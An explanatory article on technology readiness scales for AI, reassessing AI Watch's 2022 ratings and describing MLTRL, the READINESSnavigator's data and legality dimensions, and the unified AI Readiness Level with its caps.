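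The chart also can't show most of what Waymo has achieved since 2020. Its levels measure driver effort, so a service covering a few suburbs of Phoenix and one covering 14 cities both count as level 4 at TRL 9.

### Machine translation

The five levels of translation come from a classification published in 1992. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues admit that it is awkward as a scale of generality. The first three levels mostly describe how much of the work a person does, levels 3 and 4 differ in quality, and only the step from level 4 to level 5 is about generality. The researchers kept the scale because they considered the last two levels the most interesting.

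AI Watch's case for rating machine translation TRL 1 to 3 at level 4 was weak. It cited a 2006 study of translation in restricted settings, and it cited Wikipedia for the view that machine translation was no satisfactory substitute for specialist translators. It didn't discuss Météo, a program that translated Canadian weather bulletins from English into French from the late 1970s until 2001. Translators checked Météo's output but corrected only a small share of it. An assessor could argue about whether that counts as fully automatic, but a program in daily use for two decades was well past a laboratory proof of concept.

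The 2022 edition contains evidence against its own rating. In the section on multi-modal models, the team writes that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 could translate, summarize and write essays almost indistinguishably from a person. But the team carried over the translation section from 2020 without taking this into account.

For level 5, AI Watch called high-quality translation of any text a "utopia" in the short or medium term. Its main example was literature, where a program would have to follow the context, choose between near-synonyms and handle metaphor and humour.

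The WMT shared task, a yearly competition among translation researchers, shows how far the field has moved. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers chose more complex source texts, had systems translate whole documents and paid professional annotators to judge the results. Translating whole documents directly tests the ability to use context, which the AI Watch team had thought was missing. The switch to harder texts also suggests that the older ones no longer separated good systems from very good ones.

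A test on long and difficult documents resembles what the TRL scale calls a relevant environment, so it supports TRL 6 for level 5. The case for TRL 9 is that people already use unedited automatic translation for nearly every kind of text. Nobody can settle whether those translations are "high quality", because AI Watch gave no test for it.

Expert judges might not settle it either. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) compares detailed assessments of translations by humans and language models. Agreement was often low and varied widely with the marking scheme, the language pair and the subject. In some tasks, a language model agreed with a human about as well as two humans agreed with each other. The paper attributes the low agreement partly to the subjectivity of the work and partly to differences in the judges' skill, training, motivation and leniency.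 Two competent judges could therefore read the same translation and put the program that produced it at different generality levels.

The competition's organisers are still working on how to run human evaluation. Their 2026 overview paper, listed in the conference programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page, is on this subject.

I would be less cautious about level 4.

Automatic translation of product listings, support pages and similar restricted material is an ordinary commercial service, which qualifies it for TRL 9 under the rubric.

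### Speech recognition

Level 3 requires a system to handle an open vocabulary, distant microphones, noise, echo, accents and disorganised speech, and to record who said what, but only in restricted contexts. When Martínez-Plumed and colleagues explain its rating of TRL 3 to 7, however, they say that programs can't cope with many speakers, languages and regional accents in *unrestricted* contexts, which is an objection to level 4. They do add that programs made common mistakes in controlled settings too.

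By 2020, YouTube had been captioning videos automatically for about a decade, and several companies sold software that transcribed meetings and labelled the speakers. Under the best-team rule, these products suggest a rating above 7. But the captions were often poor, so an assessor could reasonably have doubted that they met the level's requirements for handling noise and accents.

That doubt is much weaker now. In September 2022, a few months after the second edition, OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser trained on about 680,000 hours of recordings in nearly a hundred languages. Live captions have since become a standard feature of phones and video-meeting software. TRL 9 for level 3 is based on the everyday use of these products. The rubric doesn't cover how often they get a word wrong, which a court or a hospital would also want to know.

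The definition of level 4 is muddled. The team says at the outset that it will assess transcription and not the understanding of speech, but then includes emotion, meaningful pauses and the speaker's intention among the long-term goals at level 4. A program can transcribe a sarcastic remark correctly without detecting the sarcasm. Level 4 may be close to TRL 9 for transcription in widely spoken languages, but no assessor could rate it for native-level understanding in every language and in any conditions without first rewriting the definition.

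### Common sense and multi-modal models

The 2022 edition rates common sense twice. It puts level 3 of expert systems, which is common sense, at TRL 1 because Martínez-Plumed and colleagues had seen nothing resembling true common-sense reasoning, even in research. It puts level 3 of multi-modal models, which covers both common sense and reasoning, at TRL 1 to 3. The team knew that language programs were doing well on the Winograd Schema Challenge, in which a program uses everyday knowledge to work out what a pronoun refers to. But they cited critics who doubted that better scores meant real progress.

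Level 2 of multi-modal models is the clearest case of fast progress. AI Watch rated it TRL 3 to 5, which was fair because most of the work then dealt with ordinary colour images and a few standard vision tasks. In September 2023, sixteen months after the report, OpenAI began letting ChatGPT users submit photographs and speak to the chatbot. Chatbots that accept pictures and sound are now common consumer products, which is TRL 9. The definition also mentions different "environments". Readiness is lower if that includes a robot acting in a kitchen, but weaker cases don't count under the best-domain rule.

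For level 3, the report lists physics, cause and effect, time and theory of mind, which is the ability to work out what other people believe or want, but it doesn't specify any task that a system would have to perform. Even so, AI's ability in mathematics and programming is clear. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and programmers now routinely give AI agents long tasks that require a plan. The 2022 edition had named high-level planning as a core challenge because language models tended to predict only the next small step. Whether AI has theory of mind or understands everyday physics remains undecided because there is no agreed test.

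The same models are relevant to level 3 of expert systems. Chatbots arguably qualify as expert systems, since the AI Watch team counted IBM's Watson, which combined several techniques, as one "in a limited sense". Chatbots with broad knowledge are certainly in everyday use, but their ability to recognize the limits of that knowledge is less established, since they still present falsehoods as fact.

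### Wrong ratings and uninformative ones

Some of the apparent progress since 2022 comes from ratings that were too low when the team made them. Level 4 driving and translation in restricted subjects were underrated, and level 3 speech recognition probably was too. In each case a product was already in use in a narrow setting, which the generality level allowed. The team seems to have wanted better quality or wider coverage than its rubric required. As a result, not all of translation's rise from TRL 1–3 to TRL 9 reflects progress made in the last few years.

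AI Watch's rating of multi-modal models, by contrast, was right, but it did not indicate that a product was sixteen months away. The chevron nozzle took about seven years, and the level definitions do not distinguish the two cases.

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues based their predictions on the obstacles each technology faced, not on its TRL. Level 4 speech recognition and level 3 multi-modal reasoning are both rated TRL 1 to 3, but the team expected them to progress at different speeds. It expected speech recognition to cope with noise and accents in the short or medium term, since larger datasets and models would help, and this was a good prediction. It was too pessimistic about reasoning, where it expected progress only in the longer term, partly because suitable training data were scarce.

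The idea that technologies with flat curves would progress faster has had mixed results. The team counted multi-modal models and self-driving cars among the flat curves and expert systems among the steep ones. Multi-modal models did advance quickly. Driverless taxis spread, but level 5 self-driving is still a distant prospect. Common sense improved mainly through larger language models, which use techniques that the 2022 edition describes as decades old, rather than through the new foundations that a steep curve was supposed to require. The team put translation and speech recognition in neither group, which leaves three cases, too few to confirm or reject the idea.

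Another problem is that each technology has its own chart. Large language models, which came from outside the traditional research on translation and common-sense reasoning, improved both at about the same time. Someone who studied only the translation chart in 2022 would have had no reason to look at the chart for multi-modal models, which was the better guide to what came next.

Even a perfect reassessment wouldn't make these ratings a measure of how fast each technology advanced. Level 3 speech recognition has moved from somewhere between TRL 3 and 7 to TRL 9, a gain of two to six levels, over four and a half to six years. TRL steps aren't equal, but even if they were, the pace could be anywhere from a third of a level to more than one level a year.

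Reviewing low ratings after the fact also tends to find underestimates, because a technology rated TRL 1 can only move up. In a fairer test, a new panel would rate all sixteen technologies again, using definitions tightened beforehand and without seeing the old ratings.

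## Machine Learning Technology Readiness Levels: a development process with reviews at each step

Machine Learning Technology Readiness Levels (MLTRL) are for a team that is building one system and has to decide what to do next, whereas the AI Watch team rated whole technologies from the outside. The framework has ten levels, from 0 to 9. Each level is a stage of work that ends with a review the project must pass before it moves up.

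Lavin and Renard, both at Augustus Intelligence, published the first version in a 2020 workshop paper, *Technology Readiness Levels for AI & ML*. They complained that teams tested models on a handful of datasets and then rushed them into products. They wanted something like the staged development of spacecraft, but considered NASA's full procedure overkill. Their version, called TRL4ML, described each level in a short paragraph and used one example throughout, an algorithm for positioning solar panels.

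*Technology readiness levels for machine learning systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2022), published in *Nature Communications*, is the fullest account. Its fifteen authors include people at Nvidia, Spotify, Microsoft Research and NASA's Jet Propulsion Lab. Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2021) posted a preprint with the same title. The longer versions added data requirements for every level, named three kinds of return to a lower level and described five cases.

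### The ten levels

| Level | Work | Data | Code | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. First principles | Reading, mathematics and a research plan | None needed, but the team considers what it could obtain | None needed | Head of the research team |
| 1. Goal-oriented research | Small experiments on particular properties of the model | A sample, real or synthetic | Research-calibre: quick and untidy, with version control | Other members of the research team |
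| 2. Proof of principle | Tests in simulated conditions | Public benchmarks, or simulated data close to real data | Research-calibre | Members not specified; they check the research claims and whether the results are reproducible |
| 3. System development | Rewriting the code so that others can build on it | Much as at Level 2, with fixed test sets | Prototype-calibre: tested, documented and well organised | Researchers, applied AI staff and engineers |
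| 4. Proof of concept | Quick demonstrations in possible applications | Real, representative data | Prototype-calibre | Researchers, engineers, subject experts and product managers |
| 5. Capability | Handoff from research to product | As at Level 4, but ready for many more users | Prototype-calibre, shared through demonstrations or an interface | A mixed group that has to agree on the product requirements |
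| 6. Application development | Engineering for specific uses | Deliberately difficult examples and data from new sources | Product-calibre: exact specifications and thorough tests | Members not specified; they check code, requirements, ethics and legal compliance |
| 7. Integration | Connecting the model to existing systems | A fixed reference dataset and tests for faulty data | Product-calibre | Members not specified; they check the data pipelines and tests |
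| 8. Mission-ready | Tests of the final system under expected conditions | Automatic records of incoming data | Product-calibre, with regular stress tests | Representatives of everybody with a stake in the system |
| 9. Deployment | Monitoring, maintenance and improvement | Live data, with checks for change | Product-calibre | Owners and other stakeholders, at regular intervals |

At Level 1 the aim is to run many experiments quickly, so Lavin and colleagues tolerate hacky code and even discourage full test coverage. Level 3 is mainly for cleaning up that code. The programmers still expect to discard it eventually, but at this level other people must be able to read, run and extend it.

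Real data become compulsory at Level 4. Synthetic data can closely imitate real data, but in the authors' view they can't provide enough confidence by themselves. At this level, the team also starts reporting measures of success besides accuracy, including running costs and something a user would notice, such as the number of bad suggestions near the top of a list of recommendations.

Level 5 is the handoff from research to product, and it is meant to be hard to pass because the organisation is committing money and staff. The technology becomes a "capability", meaning part of a larger application. For example, a technique for estimating distance from pairs of images becomes a capability when a mobile robot can use it to produce depth images. The researchers have to share what they know through demonstrations, example programs or an interface, so that the project doesn't depend on one developer.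 According to Lavin and colleagues, companies commonly skip this step and go straight from a trained model to deployment.

MLTRL differs most from ordinary software testing in its tests at Levels 6 to 8. Engineers keep a "golden dataset", a fixed set of cases on which they compare each new model with the last one. They also use metamorphic tests, in which they alter the input and check that the output changes, or stays the same, as it should. For example, a program that classifies tissue should give the same answer when an engineer rotates the picture, and the engineer can test this without knowing the right diagnosis. At Level 8 the team may run the model in shadow mode, where it receives live data but nobody acts on its output, or release it to a small group of users first.

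### Reviews, requirements and cards

At a gated review, the team presents its work against written requirements, the panel decides where the project goes next, and everyone discusses how the process went. If the panel doesn't pass the project, it lists the remaining tasks. After a pass, the team spends a day or two on a post-mortem. The organisation doesn't have to continue after a pass, and projects often pause after Level 4 until money or staff become available.

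A requirement is a single documented need. In an example from the project's public repository, *Machine Learning Technology Readiness Levels*, the solar panel system's optimisation module must take less than 5% of the control software's total running time. Each requirement needs a plan for verification, which checks whether the team built the product correctly, and validation, which checks whether it is the right product. A timing test would verify the 5% limit, while validation would include asking the solar farm's operators whether they need the module. The team writes research requirements at Level 2 and must verify and validate them by Level 5, when it drafts the product requirements that guide the later levels.

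Each requirement also has a risk score:

risk = *p*(failure) × value

Here *p*(failure) is the probability that the component fails, and the component's value is a whole number from 1 to 10. Suppose a tumour classifier has a 2% chance of failure and a value of 10, while the screen that displays its results has a 10% chance and a value of 3. The scores are 0.2 and 0.3, so the screen ranks as the greater risk. That ranking depends on a probability that is very hard to estimate for a learned model, and on a scale that lets the most important component count at most ten times as much as the least important. Lavin and colleagues set no score at which a project has to stop, so the formula is more useful as a starting point for discussion than as a rule for making decisions.

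The TRL Card is a document that accompanies a project through the levels. Its administrative part lists the owners, the reviewers and the versions of the code, model and data. The more valuable part records what developers usually know but don't write down, including assumptions, gaps in the data and known failures. For example, the repository's Level 8 card for the solar panels describes a rare fault, seen only in simulation, in which the software turned the two halves of a solar field by different angles and then turned them back on the next cycle. Adding random noise to some of the motors fixed the fault, but a new engineer would have a hard time working out from the code why the noise was there.

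Every review also includes an ethics checklist, which each organisation writes for itself. In the repository's example, which comes from a company of 200 people, the project team has to answer fifteen questions after development, with a paragraph for each. The questions include whether the team has compared error rates across groups of users and whether it can shut the software down once it is in use.

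The quality of the answers still depends on the people who write them. On their sample card for the solar panels, Lavin and Renard declared that the datasets "do not represent any biases". A reviewer should have questioned this, since the same card shows that the team had simulated additional regions and climates, presumably because the client's data covered too few of them.

### From geometry to brain tissue

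The most detailed medical example is a tool for neuropathologists, who examine brain tissue from surgery for signs of cancer. It began at Level 0 with no medical purpose, when Louise Naud and Alexander Lavin were studying how a model arranges data in curved spaces. In a hyperbolic space, the available room grows very quickly with distance from the centre, much as a tree has more twigs than branches. They found that unlabelled data in such a space formed a hierarchy, and the reviewers suggested trying this on images.

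At Level 2 the team made synthetic images with specific features and checked whether the model picked them out. The results were promising for anomaly detection (finding images that don't resemble the rest), so the reviewers sent the project on to applied development.

During Levels 3 to 5, the team chose two applications, brain tissue and defects in metal surfaces. The reviews led to requirements that the tool explain its results, show a confidence level for them and keep an expert involved. They also identified a possible feedback loop well before anyone could have observed it in use. Pathologists might use the tool mainly for slides they found difficult, so the incoming data would gradually stop resembling the training data, a problem known as distribution shift.

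Lavin and colleagues included a sample Level 4 card for the tool in their preprint. The model first arranges the slide images by type of tissue, an expert then selects points to inspect, and a second model classifies them. The card lists accuracy above 97% on the five main types of brain cancer, at about one second per slide. It also includes warnings that the training images and the images the tool is used on must come from exactly the same sensor, that a change of imaging source requires full retraining, and that nobody has validated the tool for other diseases.

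These warnings are more informative than the level. A hospital with a different scanner would learn from them, but not from "Level 4", that the 97% doesn't apply to it. But the card omits how many slides the team tested and whether the slides were real, and parts of it are clearly invented. It lists S. Wozniak and S. Jobs as the product's owner and reviewer, as does the 2020 card for solar panels, and the two cards share component codes. The card therefore shows how to fill in the form, but it is weak evidence for the tool's accuracy.

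At Level 6 the medical project split, with some people continuing to work on the product while others worked with clinicians on better ways to process the data. A pharmaceutical company then took over the tool to integrate it into its own software. Lavin and colleagues credit the MLTRL documents with making the transfer easier, but do not report whether pathologists used the tool afterward or how accurate it was in practice.

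More is known about the manufacturing version, which did reach deployment. Differences in the data between sites upset the balance between false alarms and missed defects, so the team added a check for this to the automated tests.

One of the other four cases, a recycling app, started at Level 4 with an existing image-recognition model. Its main problem was a shortage of balanced, well-labelled photographs of rubbish, so the team generated synthetic images and used statistical tests to compare them with real ones. In another case, the particle physics project Etalumis had to connect its methods to a simulator with a million lines of code, which nobody could realistically rewrite. Planning for this at Level 3 avoided a much larger problem later.

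In the medical diagnosis case, doctors had to specify which diseases cause which symptoms before the project could leave Level 0. The team also needed a mathematical proof that the available data could answer its question. The last case is CAMS, a NASA project that finds meteors in footage from hundreds of cameras. Fireflies and other insects at its stations in Australia and New Zealand caused false detections, which shows why monitoring matters.

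### Planned returns to lower levels

A switchback is a recorded return from a higher level to a lower one. The returned component has to go through the work and reviews of the intervening levels again, so a switchback involves more than retraining a model on new data. Lavin and colleagues argue that trying to eliminate switchbacks can stifle useful ideas without making development more efficient. They distinguish three types of switchback.

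**Discovery switchbacks** happen when the team finds a technical gap. For instance, engineers at Level 6 may learn that an algorithm works only with a class of camera that the final product might not have. They then send the algorithm back to Level 3 to test it on the cheaper camera that the product might use instead.

**Review switchbacks** are decisions by a review panel to return work to an earlier level, typically from Level 6 or 7 to Level 4, often for reasons of money or timing. In a small example from the meteor project, the team tried a method for learning from unlabelled footage at Level 8, and it slightly improved the scores. They returned the method to Level 7 for the next version to avoid delaying the current one.

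**Embedded switchbacks** are part of the process from the start. One goes from Level 4 to Level 2, so researchers can improve a method after seeing it in a realistic setting. The physics team used it to develop a faster way to analyse simulations while the rest of the project continued.

The embedded switchback from Level 9 is less clear. Lavin and colleagues require any change to a deployed component to go back to Level 7 or earlier in their description of deployment, but elsewhere in the paper they give the planned return as Level 9 to Level 4. In the first version, Lavin and Renard sent new features to Level 6 and new research ideas to Level 3. A company that adopts MLTRL therefore has to set its own rule. A sensible compromise would be to send modified components to Level 7 and new methods to Level 4.

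Monitoring provides much of the information for these decisions. The team watches for data drift, in which the inputs change, and concept drift, in which the right answer for the same input changes. A hospital's new scanner would cause data drift. Concept drift would occur if pathologists redefined a type of tumour, because the same slides would then need different labels. Correct answers often arrive late, so the system has to store its predictions until somebody can check them.

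The owners also repeat the Level 9 review at regular intervals, set according to the system and its use, and can recommend a switchback. Repeating the review addresses the problem of outdated ratings.

### The level of a whole system

Most AI products contain several models along with data pipelines and ordinary software. MLTRL assigns levels to the parts and then applies the minimum rule, under which the system's level is the lowest among them:

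*L*(system) = min(*L*₁, *L*₂, …, *L*ₙ)

If an app has a camera module at Level 9, a database at Level 8 and a new image classifier at Level 4, the app is at Level 4, the level of its least mature part. Only work on the classifier can raise the app's level, so the team has a reason to improve the weakest part. The rule also prevents a team from hiding an experimental model inside a mature product, which an average would allow (here it would be 7).

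The rule works less well for faults that arise between components. Two modules may both have reached Level 8 in other products and still fail when engineers first connect them. Lavin and colleagues had this problem with the recycling app, which used parts that other projects had validated. Combining them caused many difficulties, and the team started the whole app at Level 4. It is therefore safer to treat the minimum as an upper limit than as the system's actual level.

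The minimum also doesn't capture how errors accumulate. If the app needs all three models to be right, and each is right 95% of the time with independent errors, the app succeeds about 86% of the time (0.95³). It could therefore be too unreliable to sell even if all three models are at Level 9. The authors acknowledge that there is no general method for tracing uncertainty through a complex AI system.

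### Differences from NASA's scale

MLTRL begins at Level 0, for untested theory. AI Watch considered such a level and rejected it. The level makes sense in MLTRL because the framework is a guide to work, and theoretical research also needs planning and review. Few companies will use Level 0, since most projects start with existing methods.

A bigger change is that the levels depend on how the team works as well as on where it has tested the system. Level 3 is almost entirely about code, and even an excellent model can't pass it if the code is untidy. A mediocre model can pass, because MLTRL sets no minimum accuracy beyond the team's own requirements. The meteor project was only at Level 5 when its team opened a website where the public could see the previous night's meteors and check the model's predictions. NASA would probably call that a prototype in its operational environment, which is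 TRL 7.

The same number can mean different things on the two scales. *RAIL* (Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez, 2026), which develops a scale of its own, pairs MLTRL Level 2 with TRL 3, and MLTRL Level 4 with TRL 5. The scales also seem to differ in what it means to be at a level. NASA assigns a TRL after the tests for it have succeeded, whereas an MLTRL project appears to be at a level while it does that level's work. According to the repository's Level 4 card, for example, the team has just finished tidying its code, which is the task of Level 3. The card mentions benchmark tests but none of the real data that Level 4 requires.

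NASA and MLTRL also treat improvements differently. NASA rates an upgrade as a separate item, and the existing design keeps its level. In MLTRL, returning to an earlier level is a normal part of the schedule, and Level 9 is a maintenance period that lasts until the owners retire the system.

Lavin and colleagues hope MLTRL will become a common measure across teams and industries. They also tell each organisation to adapt the process to its own resources, which conflicts with that aim. Two companies with different checklists, panels and requirements can both report Level 7 without having done comparable work. Within one company, where the same people run the reviews, the levels should be much more consistent.

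### Evidence from practice

Lavin and colleagues describe MLTRL as "proven" and "industry-hardened". Their evidence is the five cases, and they took part in all of them. Every case is a success, and the paper contains no figures for faults caught, time saved or projects that a review stopped. Many of the claimed benefits are guesses about what would have happened without MLTRL. For example, they consider it unlikely that the meteor team would otherwise have had early feedback from users, but plenty of teams put a trial version on a website without such a framework.

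Another reason for caution is that the project to automate the meteor search ran in 2017, three years before Lavin and Renard published their levels. Its members may have worked with an early version, or somebody may have applied the levels to the project afterwards. In the second case, the project would show only that MLTRL can describe good practice, not that it causes it.

There are some signs that other people use the levels, mostly as a vocabulary. Mayo Clinic Laboratories published a teaching case by two of the clinic's doctors, EzzAddin Al Wahsh and Christopher Garcia, in which readers rate an imaginary model that predicts which patients will have a bad experience at a laboratory. The answer is Level 4, because the team has real data and prototype code but no product specifications. The two doctors also suggest using TRL Cards to help write protocols for clinical trials. The case shows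 that outsiders can understand the levels, but no hospital ran a project with them.

The project's repository offers a template and invites other teams to contribute their cards. Its two completed examples are both for the solar panel algorithm, and all the owners and reviewers listed on them co-wrote the 2022 paper. Companies may be using MLTRL privately, since the cards normally stay on internal websites.

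Researchers reviewing published studies have often chosen other versions of the scale. *Validating Digital Scribes*, a review of software that writes up medical consultations, uses Fleuren and colleagues' healthcare adaptation. *Machine Learning for Human-Autonomy Teaming in Surgical Skill Assessment* adapts NASA's levels directly. *Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders* (Souei, Ur Rehman and colleagues, 2026) grades 239 studies with adapted TRLs. MLTRL is awkward to use in such reviews because journal articles rarely show who reviewed the code or what the panel decided.

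Vasquez and colleagues make the same point as a criticism. MLTRL assumes access to a project's internal records, which descriptions of the work rarely include, so an investor or a government office can't readily assign a level. Vasquez and colleagues still borrowed much from MLTRL, including the definitions of several stages, the minimum rule and the requirement for monitoring at the top level. Their objection matters less to a company rating its own projects, but it matters a great deal if the company advertises the result, because customers who can't see the cards have to take the level on trust.

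No published study appears to compare teams that use MLTRL with similar teams that don't. *An empirical guide to MLOps adoption* (John, Olsson and Bosch, 2025) uses a multiple-case study to develop a maturity model for MLOps, the set of practices for deploying and maintaining machine learning. It doesn't test MLTRL, but it shows that researchers can study such practices directly.

Lavin and colleagues suggest that an organisation could gather better evidence by recording how long each project spends at each level and which switchbacks are most common. Such records from several companies, combined with data on failures after release, would show whether the reviews catch problems early enough to justify their cost.

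The paper also recommends using levels as performance targets, which could distort the data. A manager whose bonus depends on reaching Level 7 by June has a reason to choose lenient reviewers and narrow requirements. The AI Watch team worried about a similar incentive in European research funding.

### Building on a pretrained general-purpose model

Many teams now begin with a large model already trained by a supplier, often a language model used over the internet. MLTRL dates from slightly earlier. Lavin and colleagues submitted their paper in December 2020, and it was published about six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The paper does cover pretrained models in general. They say that most projects fall within Levels 3 to 9, and they criticise companies that adjust a pretrained model on their own data and deploy it without the work of Levels 5 to 7. Once in the process, a project may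 not skip a level.

An off-the-shelf model for recognising objects would start at Level 4 in Lavin and Renard's earlier version and at Level 3 in the 2022 paper. Both versions require the team to test the model again for its own purpose, however widely other people use it. This is right for general-purpose models, because their readiness varies from one use to the next.

Suppose a hospital uses an outside supplier's language model to build a tool that summarises patient records. Levels 4 to 9 fit this project fairly well. The hospital can test the tool on real records, write product requirements and connect it to its other software. It can then run the tool in shadow mode while doctors write their summaries as usual. The golden dataset is especially useful when the supplier offers a new model, because the hospital can run the same records through the old and new versions and compare the results.

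The parts of MLTRL that assume control over the model fit less well. The card template in the *Machine Learning Technology Readiness Levels* repository includes an entry for the precise data and conditions used to train the model. The hospital probably can't fill this in, because suppliers seldom publish the information. The tool should return to Level 7 when the model changes, but the hospital can follow that rule only if the supplier announces the change and keeps the old version available during the tests.

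Longer switchbacks may be impossible. If the tool invents a drug allergy, the hospital can rewrite its instructions, add an automatic check against the patient's record or find another supplier. It can't return to Level 2 to investigate how the model learned to do this. Lavin and colleagues advise against switching back to a level that the team never completed, and warn that teams which start at Level 4 may not be equipped for earlier research. But they don't explain what such a team should do when the fault lies in those earlier levels.

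The other difficulty is time. A programmer can connect a language model to a database in an afternoon, but a series of formal reviews would take far longer. The paper accepts that MLTRL may be excessive for simple uses and that part of it may be enough, but does not specify which part. For the hospital, a reasonable selection would be the tests on real records at Level 4, the legal and ethical checks at Level 6, the shadow trial at Level 8 and continued monitoring at Level 9. A team that uses the same model to suggest names for office meeting rooms could do much less.

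## Scales that let data, law or use case limit the level

Under MLTRL's minimum rule, a system has the level of its least mature component. *Assessing Technology Readiness for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning based Innovations* (Eljasik-Swoboda, Rathgeber and Hasenauer, 2019) had already applied the same rule to the conditions that an AI project depends on, such as permission to use its data. The paper, by a group in Vienna, added six of these conditions, or dimensions, to the READINESSnavigator, software that inventors and investors use to judge whether a new product is ready to sell.

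The software already had three nine-level scales for technology, covering intellectual property protection, integration with customers' systems, and manufacturing, and four others for the market. The manufacturing scale dealt mostly with physical goods, so the group replaced it for AI projects with the six dimensions in the table.

| Dimension | Levels | What the levels cover |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 6 | From a vague idea of using AI to a complete specification, with success criteria at level 5 |
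| Algorithm | 8 | From no known approach to use in production, with tests on real data at level 5 and tuning at level 6 |
| Data existence | 9 | From no data and no known way to gather them to existing data and a working process for collecting more |
| Data format and quality | 5 | Understanding the format, finding a way to measure quality, and having data of high quality |
| Data legality | 8 | From complete uncertainty to a supreme court ruling that explicitly allows the use |
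| Expert knowledge | At least 7 | From not knowing which field of knowledge matters to having that knowledge in machine-readable form |

Suppose a company wants to build a program that finds cracks in photographs of jet-engine blades. To reach a high specification level, the company has to define success, for instance by setting the smallest crack that the program must find. It also needs a suitable measure of effectiveness, such as precision (the share of the program's alarms that are real cracks) or recall (the share of real cracks that it finds). An airline would probably care more about recall, because a missed crack could destroy an engine.

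Data existence and data quality are separate dimensions because a company can have a million photographs and still have poor data. Eljasik-Swoboda and colleagues warn about social bias and class imbalance, in which one kind of example greatly outnumbers another. They mention tasks with one positive example for every 100,000 negative ones. If cracks were that rare, a program that never reported a crack would be right 99.999% of the time.

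On legality, the company would have to check whether the photographs include personal data, such as an inspector's name, which European law protects more strictly. It would also have to check that its product doesn't infringe any patents. Expert knowledge matters most for programs that follow hand-written rules, but this company would also need experienced inspectors to mark the cracks in the training photographs. The intermediate levels include finding the right experts and signing contracts with them.

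### Taking the lowest level

A project's overall level is its lowest level in any dimension. Some levels also have prerequisites in other dimensions. For example, an algorithm can't go above level 4 without good-quality real-world data, because developers who tune it on inaccurate data may only be fitting it to the errors.

The scales have different lengths, which complicates using the lowest level as the project's overall level. A project with excellent data is at level 5 of 5 for data quality, and that would hold the whole project at 5. Eljasik-Swoboda and colleagues therefore want to convert the levels to a common scale. Their software couldn't yet do this, so they converted the levels by hand, and they give no formula.

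The choice of formula can change which dimension is weaker. Suppose a project is at level 2 of 5 for data quality and level 3 of 8 for legality. Multiplying 2/5 and 3/8 by 9 gives 3.6 and 3.4, so legality is weaker. Rescaling both scales linearly to run from 1 to 9 gives 3.0 and 3.3, so data quality is weaker.

Most products will also never reach the top of the legal scale. The group says a company need not wait for a supreme court ruling before launch. But under a strict minimum rule, a product never challenged in court would stay below the highest overall level.

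Assessors may skip any dimension they consider irrelevant. This makes sense for a project that doesn't need expert knowledge, but a company could raise its overall level by skipping its worst dimension.

The group tried the extended software on 25 ideas for AI products at a mostly technical company. It acknowledges that it can't yet prove a benefit, because none of the ideas had fully reached the market and there was no control group. The exercise did reveal specific problems. For example, in the project closest to launch, nobody had defined exactly what the program was supposed to learn, and the team fixed this before development began. Legal and market levels tended to lag behind technical ones, partly because the company would have had to pay outside lawyers and market researchers.

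In *Artificial Intelligence for Innovation Readiness Assessment*, Eljasik-Swoboda and Rathgeber (2019) reported that the READINESSnavigator works best when someone is there to explain the method. This is a drawback for software that its developers describe as an automated coach.

### Putting the problem before the technology

Müller, Roth and Kreimeyer (2026) write in *Reframing AI readiness* that AI projects with mature technology often fail because the data is poor or the team framed the problem badly. Their use case-centred scale has eleven levels, according to Vasquez and colleagues, and requires problem framing, data audits and compliance before technical implementation.

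The use case-centred scale is stricter than a minimum rule. Under the Vienna group's method, the engine-blade company could build a model while its lawyers were still negotiating over the photographs, although the overall level would stay low. On the use case-centred scale, the company would have to settle the legal questions first, so it wouldn't spend a year on a model it couldn't sell.

The drawback is that teams often find out by experimenting which problem they can solve. A quick test might show that ordinary photographs don't capture the smallest cracks and that the company needs infrared cameras, which would change both the problem and the data to audit. MLTRL allows for this through small early experiments and planned returns to lower levels.

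### The unified AI Readiness Level

Vasquez and colleagues combined AI Watch's levels, parts of MLTRL and the Vienna group's six dimensions in the Unified AI Readiness Level (unified AIRL). It is meant to let a person or a language model rate a project from a written description, without seeing the company's records. A defence scale also called the AI Readiness Level works differently.

The first part of the scale has nine levels, numbered to match TRLs. A system's level depends on where developers have tested it. Vasquez and colleagues based the levels on the test environment rather than accuracy partly because written descriptions usually mention the environment.

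| Level | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| 1 | Principles, without experiments |
| 2 | A concept, with exploratory experiments on sample or synthetic data |
| 3 | Tests on benchmarks or in simulation, with defined measures and comparisons with other methods |
| 4 | Parts that work together in a controlled environment |
| 5 | Tests on real, representative data from the intended use |
| 6 | A demonstration within a larger workflow for people outside the research team, with written product requirements |
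| 7 | A prototype in the operational environment, such as a pilot |
| 8 | A complete system that meets all its requirements and, in a regulated field, has a certificate |
| 9 | Sustained operation, with monitoring for changes in the data and a process for retraining |

Level 9 differs most from an ordinary TRL because it requires monitoring after launch. A company that launches a product without monitoring it gets level 8, no matter how many customers it has.

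Assessors using this scale ignore plans, and if the evidence fits two neighbouring levels, they choose the lower one. A team that builds on a pretrained model doesn't inherit that model's level. Assessors judge a project by the breadth of its own claims, a rule that replaces AI Watch's second axis. For example, a company that has tested its crack detector on one type of engine gets a lower level if it claims to inspect every engine than if it claims to inspect only that type.

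The second part turns the six dimensions into caps, which are upper limits on the level. A cap of 9 has no effect, 6 is for a moderate gap and 4 is for a serious one, such as an unresolved question about the right to use the data. These values match the borders between test environments. A serious gap keeps a project at the laboratory levels, and a moderate one keeps it below the operational levels. There is also a limit of 7 for any system in a regulated field whose description doesn't mention a certificate. The formula is:

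ℓ* = min(ℓ, *c*₁, *c*₂, *c*₃, *c*₄, *c*₅, *c*₆, ρ)

Here ℓ is the level on the ladder and *c*₁ to *c*₆ are the caps. The last term, ρ, is 7 for an uncertified system in a regulated field and 9 otherwise.

Aviation is regulated, so all the terms could matter to the engine-blade company. The table covers the company from its first trial in an airline's hangar onward, assuming that incomplete success criteria count as a moderate gap in the specification.

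| Situation | ℓ | Specification cap | Legality cap | Other caps | ρ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangar trial, with incomplete success criteria and no settled right to use the photographs | 7 | 6 | 4 | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| The airline grants the right to use the photographs | 7 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 6 |
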